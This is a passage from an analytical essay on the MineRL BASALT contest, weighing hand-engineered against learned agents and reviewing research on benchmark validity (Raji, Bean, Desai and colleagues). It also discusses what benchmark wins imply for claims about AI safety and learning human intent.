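The organisers of MineRL Diamond took the opposite position and banned hand-engineering. Guss and colleagues agree that in fields such as robotics and self-driving cars, solving the task is worth more than any new algorithm developed along the way. In a video game, they think the algorithm is worth more, because a solution that depends on the game is of little use to other researchers.

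The two groups of organisers therefore agree about real tasks but disagree about what a game contest represents. Any method is fair if Minecraft represents a company's known problem, but entries shouldn't rely on knowledge of Minecraft if the game represents all the problems a general method might one day solve. BASALT's stated purpose was to promote research on learning from human feedback, and the Diamond organisers' argument fits that purpose better than BASALT's own rules did.

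Their argument leaves out a team's way of dividing up the problem, which can be useful outside the game even if the code isn't. Goecks and colleagues present their hybrid architecture as one of their paper's main contributions, and GoUp won the following year with an agent of similar design. But both agents were built for the same four tasks, so they don't show how well the architecture works elsewhere.

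Guss and colleagues also warn that multi-year contests reward teams for accumulating knowledge of the game, which leaves less room for new algorithms. BASALT's two years offer mixed evidence. GoUp's win fits the warning, but KAIROS moved away from hand-engineering, and Milani and colleagues report that teams took very different approaches in both years.

### When experts understand the parts and feedback is scarce

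Goecks and colleagues defend hybrid agents when human experts understand the parts of the task and only limited human feedback is available to learn from. They add that learning methods struggle with long tasks, such as the animal pen task, in which early steps matter much later.

The team met the first condition only in part. They understood how to pour water, but their idea of a good view was crude. One of the classifier's labels was "good waterfall view", which the team defined to mean that the agent could see water. A hand-written system can serve people's intent only as far as its developers have written that intent down, and this team left out most of what makes a view scenic.

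Scarce feedback is a weaker explanation for hand-engineered wins than it seems. In 2021 obsidian nearly won by imitating the same demonstrations. In 2022 the teams had far more demonstrations, and a hybrid agent won by a wider margin. Perhaps even the larger set had too few examples of the decisive moments, or the teams didn't have time to get better learning methods working. The image labels KAIROS used to make up for the shortage were also a large amount of human feedback.

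The defence is sound advice for an engineer with a fixed task and a deadline. Goecks and colleagues claim only that their approach has advantages for tasks that meet their conditions, so it would be unfair to blame them when readers conclude from the leaderboard that their agent would understand a new task.

### Heuristics that may not scale

When the contest launched, a commenter objected that its tasks were simple enough for hand-written rewards or heuristics to work, even if they would fail on more complex ones. The commenter would not have minded the loose rules if the task had been to follow any instruction in ordinary language.

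A rough cost comparison shows why the number of tasks matters. Suppose it takes $E$ hours to hand-engineer an agent for one task. A learning system takes $F$ hours to build once, plus $f$ hours of human feedback for each task. If both work equally well, hand-engineering $n$ tasks is cheaper as long as

$$nE < F + nf, \qquad \text{or} \qquad n < \frac{F}{E - f}$$

Suppose hand-engineering takes 100 hours per task, while learning takes 1,000 hours to build the system and 10 hours of feedback per task. Hand-engineering then takes less time for up to 11 tasks. Four tasks would take 400 hours by hand and 1,040 with learning, while twenty would take 2,000 and 1,200. A contest with four tasks can therefore favour hand-engineering even if learning is the better choice for a system that has to do hundreds of things. When teams share code between tasks, as KAIROS and GoUp did, hand-engineering remains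 faster for a larger number of tasks.

The commenter was therefore right that success on a few fixed tasks doesn't show that an approach will scale. The objection is strongest against heuristics that people write before they know what a user wants. Coding agents can now write programs for a task after they receive it, as GPT-6 Astra did for NetHack. This makes $E$ much smaller and lets task-specific code scale. The ability to work out what a person wants then lies in the model that writes the code, and a fair test would give that model instructions its developers had not seen.

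### How often benchmarks justify their claims

BASALT's problem is common, although most research on it concerns written tests and image collections. Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021), in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, argue that no fixed dataset can measure a general ability such as understanding language. Their title comes from a children's book in which a museum claims to contain everything in the world. They support the argument with a close look at two influential benchmarks:

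- GLUE, a set of language tasks, was meant to test general language understanding. Its creators collected 30 proposals in an informal survey of colleagues, then narrowed them down largely for practical reasons such as licensing and file formats.
- ImageNet is a huge collection of labelled photographs that its creators presented as covering the world of objects. In the 2011 version, 45% of the images came from the United States and only about 1% each from China and India.

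Raji and colleagues don't think larger collections of tasks would solve the problem. By the same reasoning, adding a fifth or sixth task to BASALT would not make the contest a test of following human intent in general. Raji and colleagues recommend benchmarks with a narrow, clearly stated purpose, along with other methods such as ablations, which the KAIROS team used to compare the parts of its agent.

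Two case studies can show that a problem exists but not how common it is. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) addressed this with a systematic review, *Measuring what Matters*. They began with 46,114 articles from six leading conferences and kept the 2,189 whose titles or abstracts mentioned both benchmarks and language models. A language model narrowed these to 522. From those, 29 experts selected 445 and answered 21 questions about each.

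| Finding | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Defined what they meant to measure | 78.2% |
| Gave evidence that the benchmark was valid | 53.4% |
| Compared results with a similar benchmark | 35.2% |
| Compared results with human performance | 32.4% |
| Used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty | 16.0% |

Nearly half of the definitions (47.8%) were of disputed concepts. Bean and colleagues note that alignment benchmarks often fall into this group, because people disagree about what a word like "harmlessness" means. Fewer than one in ten benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

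The exact percentages deserve some caution. Two reviewers independently read each of 46 papers, and their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect. The review also left out benchmarks that companies release without publishing at a conference. It would have excluded BASALT too, because BASALT didn't test language models.

Bean and colleagues turned their findings into a checklist for designers, with steps such as defining the concept, measuring its parts separately, keeping some test items hidden and analysing errors. These steps would have helped BASALT, but none requires designers to find out how much of a system its developers wrote by hand. The closest point is a warning that researchers who keep trying to improve their scores on a popular benchmark will develop techniques that suit that benchmark in particular.

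### Do benchmarks with the same label agree?

Desai and colleagues tested 53 language models on 56 benchmarks instead of reading papers. They gave benchmarks with similar aims the same label. They dropped eight benchmarks that had formatting problems or on which the models scored nearly the same. For the remaining 48, they checked whether benchmarks with the same label ranked the models in a similar order.

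Benchmarks of abilities such as reasoning and knowledge usually correlated with each other, but about as strongly across labels as within them, so they may all be measuring much the same thing. Benchmarks that shared a safety label, such as bias or refusing harmful requests, often had correlations that were near zero or negative. A developer could therefore look good or bad on "bias" depending on which test it chose to report.

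A shared format, such as multiple choice, predicted similar rankings on two benchmarks about twice as strongly as a shared concept did, with coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138. All four BASALT tasks used the same controls, the same kind of video and the same judges, so even a high correlation between them might come from the shared method.

BBQ, a widely used bias test, seems to measure reasoning. One of its questions is which of Maria and John is strong, given that they often go to the gym together. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A model may choose John because of a stereotype or because it reasons badly, and the score doesn't distinguish the two. Desai and colleagues found that BBQ's accuracy score correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, by 0.15 on average. Companies often report no other measure of bias when they release new models.

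Desai and colleagues point out that low correlations don't prove a benchmark is bad. "Bias" may cover several things that don't correlate with each other, and their comparison of different labels doesn't control for a model's general ability. Their main results still held when they analysed older and newer models separately.

Other recent work reaches similar conclusions with less new data. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), a review of criticism from several disciplines, relies on Raji and colleagues for its point about general abilities, so it isn't independent support for that point. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that without the results for each question, nobody can tell what drives a score. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) combines recommendations from 52 studies but leaves out the testing of AI agents, where good practice is only beginning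 to develop.

*The Benchmark Trap* makes the strongest criticism, calling many benchmarks largely useless or misleading because nobody has shown that they are valid. That is too harsh for BASALT. Its scores are reasonable evidence of how well agents did four tasks, and they are misleading only when people treat them as evidence of more than that.

### What follows for safety claims

Shah and colleagues hoped that methods of learning from human feedback would help make AI safe. Nobody knows how to define "fair" precisely enough for a machine, so lawmakers can't just require AI to be fair, but they could require companies to train systems to match what a reasonable person would mean by the word. Shah and colleagues also hoped that such methods would help powerful AI systems pursue people's real goals rather than badly specified ones. Both hopes depend on systems that can learn intent, so a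 high score from a scripted agent supports neither.

A developer who has read about Alice and the necklace could write a rule that makes her assistant compare every purchase with the rent that is due. The assistant would then pass a test based on that story, but the rule would not help if Alice booked a cheap flight for the day of her sister's wedding. Passing the test shows that the developer understood one way an instruction can go wrong, but it is little evidence that the assistant would recognise another.

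A scripted win doesn't show that a system cannot learn, because the contest didn't test how KAIROS's learned parts would respond to different demonstrations.

Hand-written rules can support narrower safety claims, sometimes better than learning can. Goecks and colleagues describe their agent's routine for getting out of water as safety-critical. An inspector can read such a rule and test it in many lakes. But the rule protects the agent only from water that the classifier recognises.

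A developer who wants to claim more than a benchmark win has to show that the system responds to what people want. The best evidence would come from retraining its learned parts, without changing the code, for a new goal chosen by someone outside the team.
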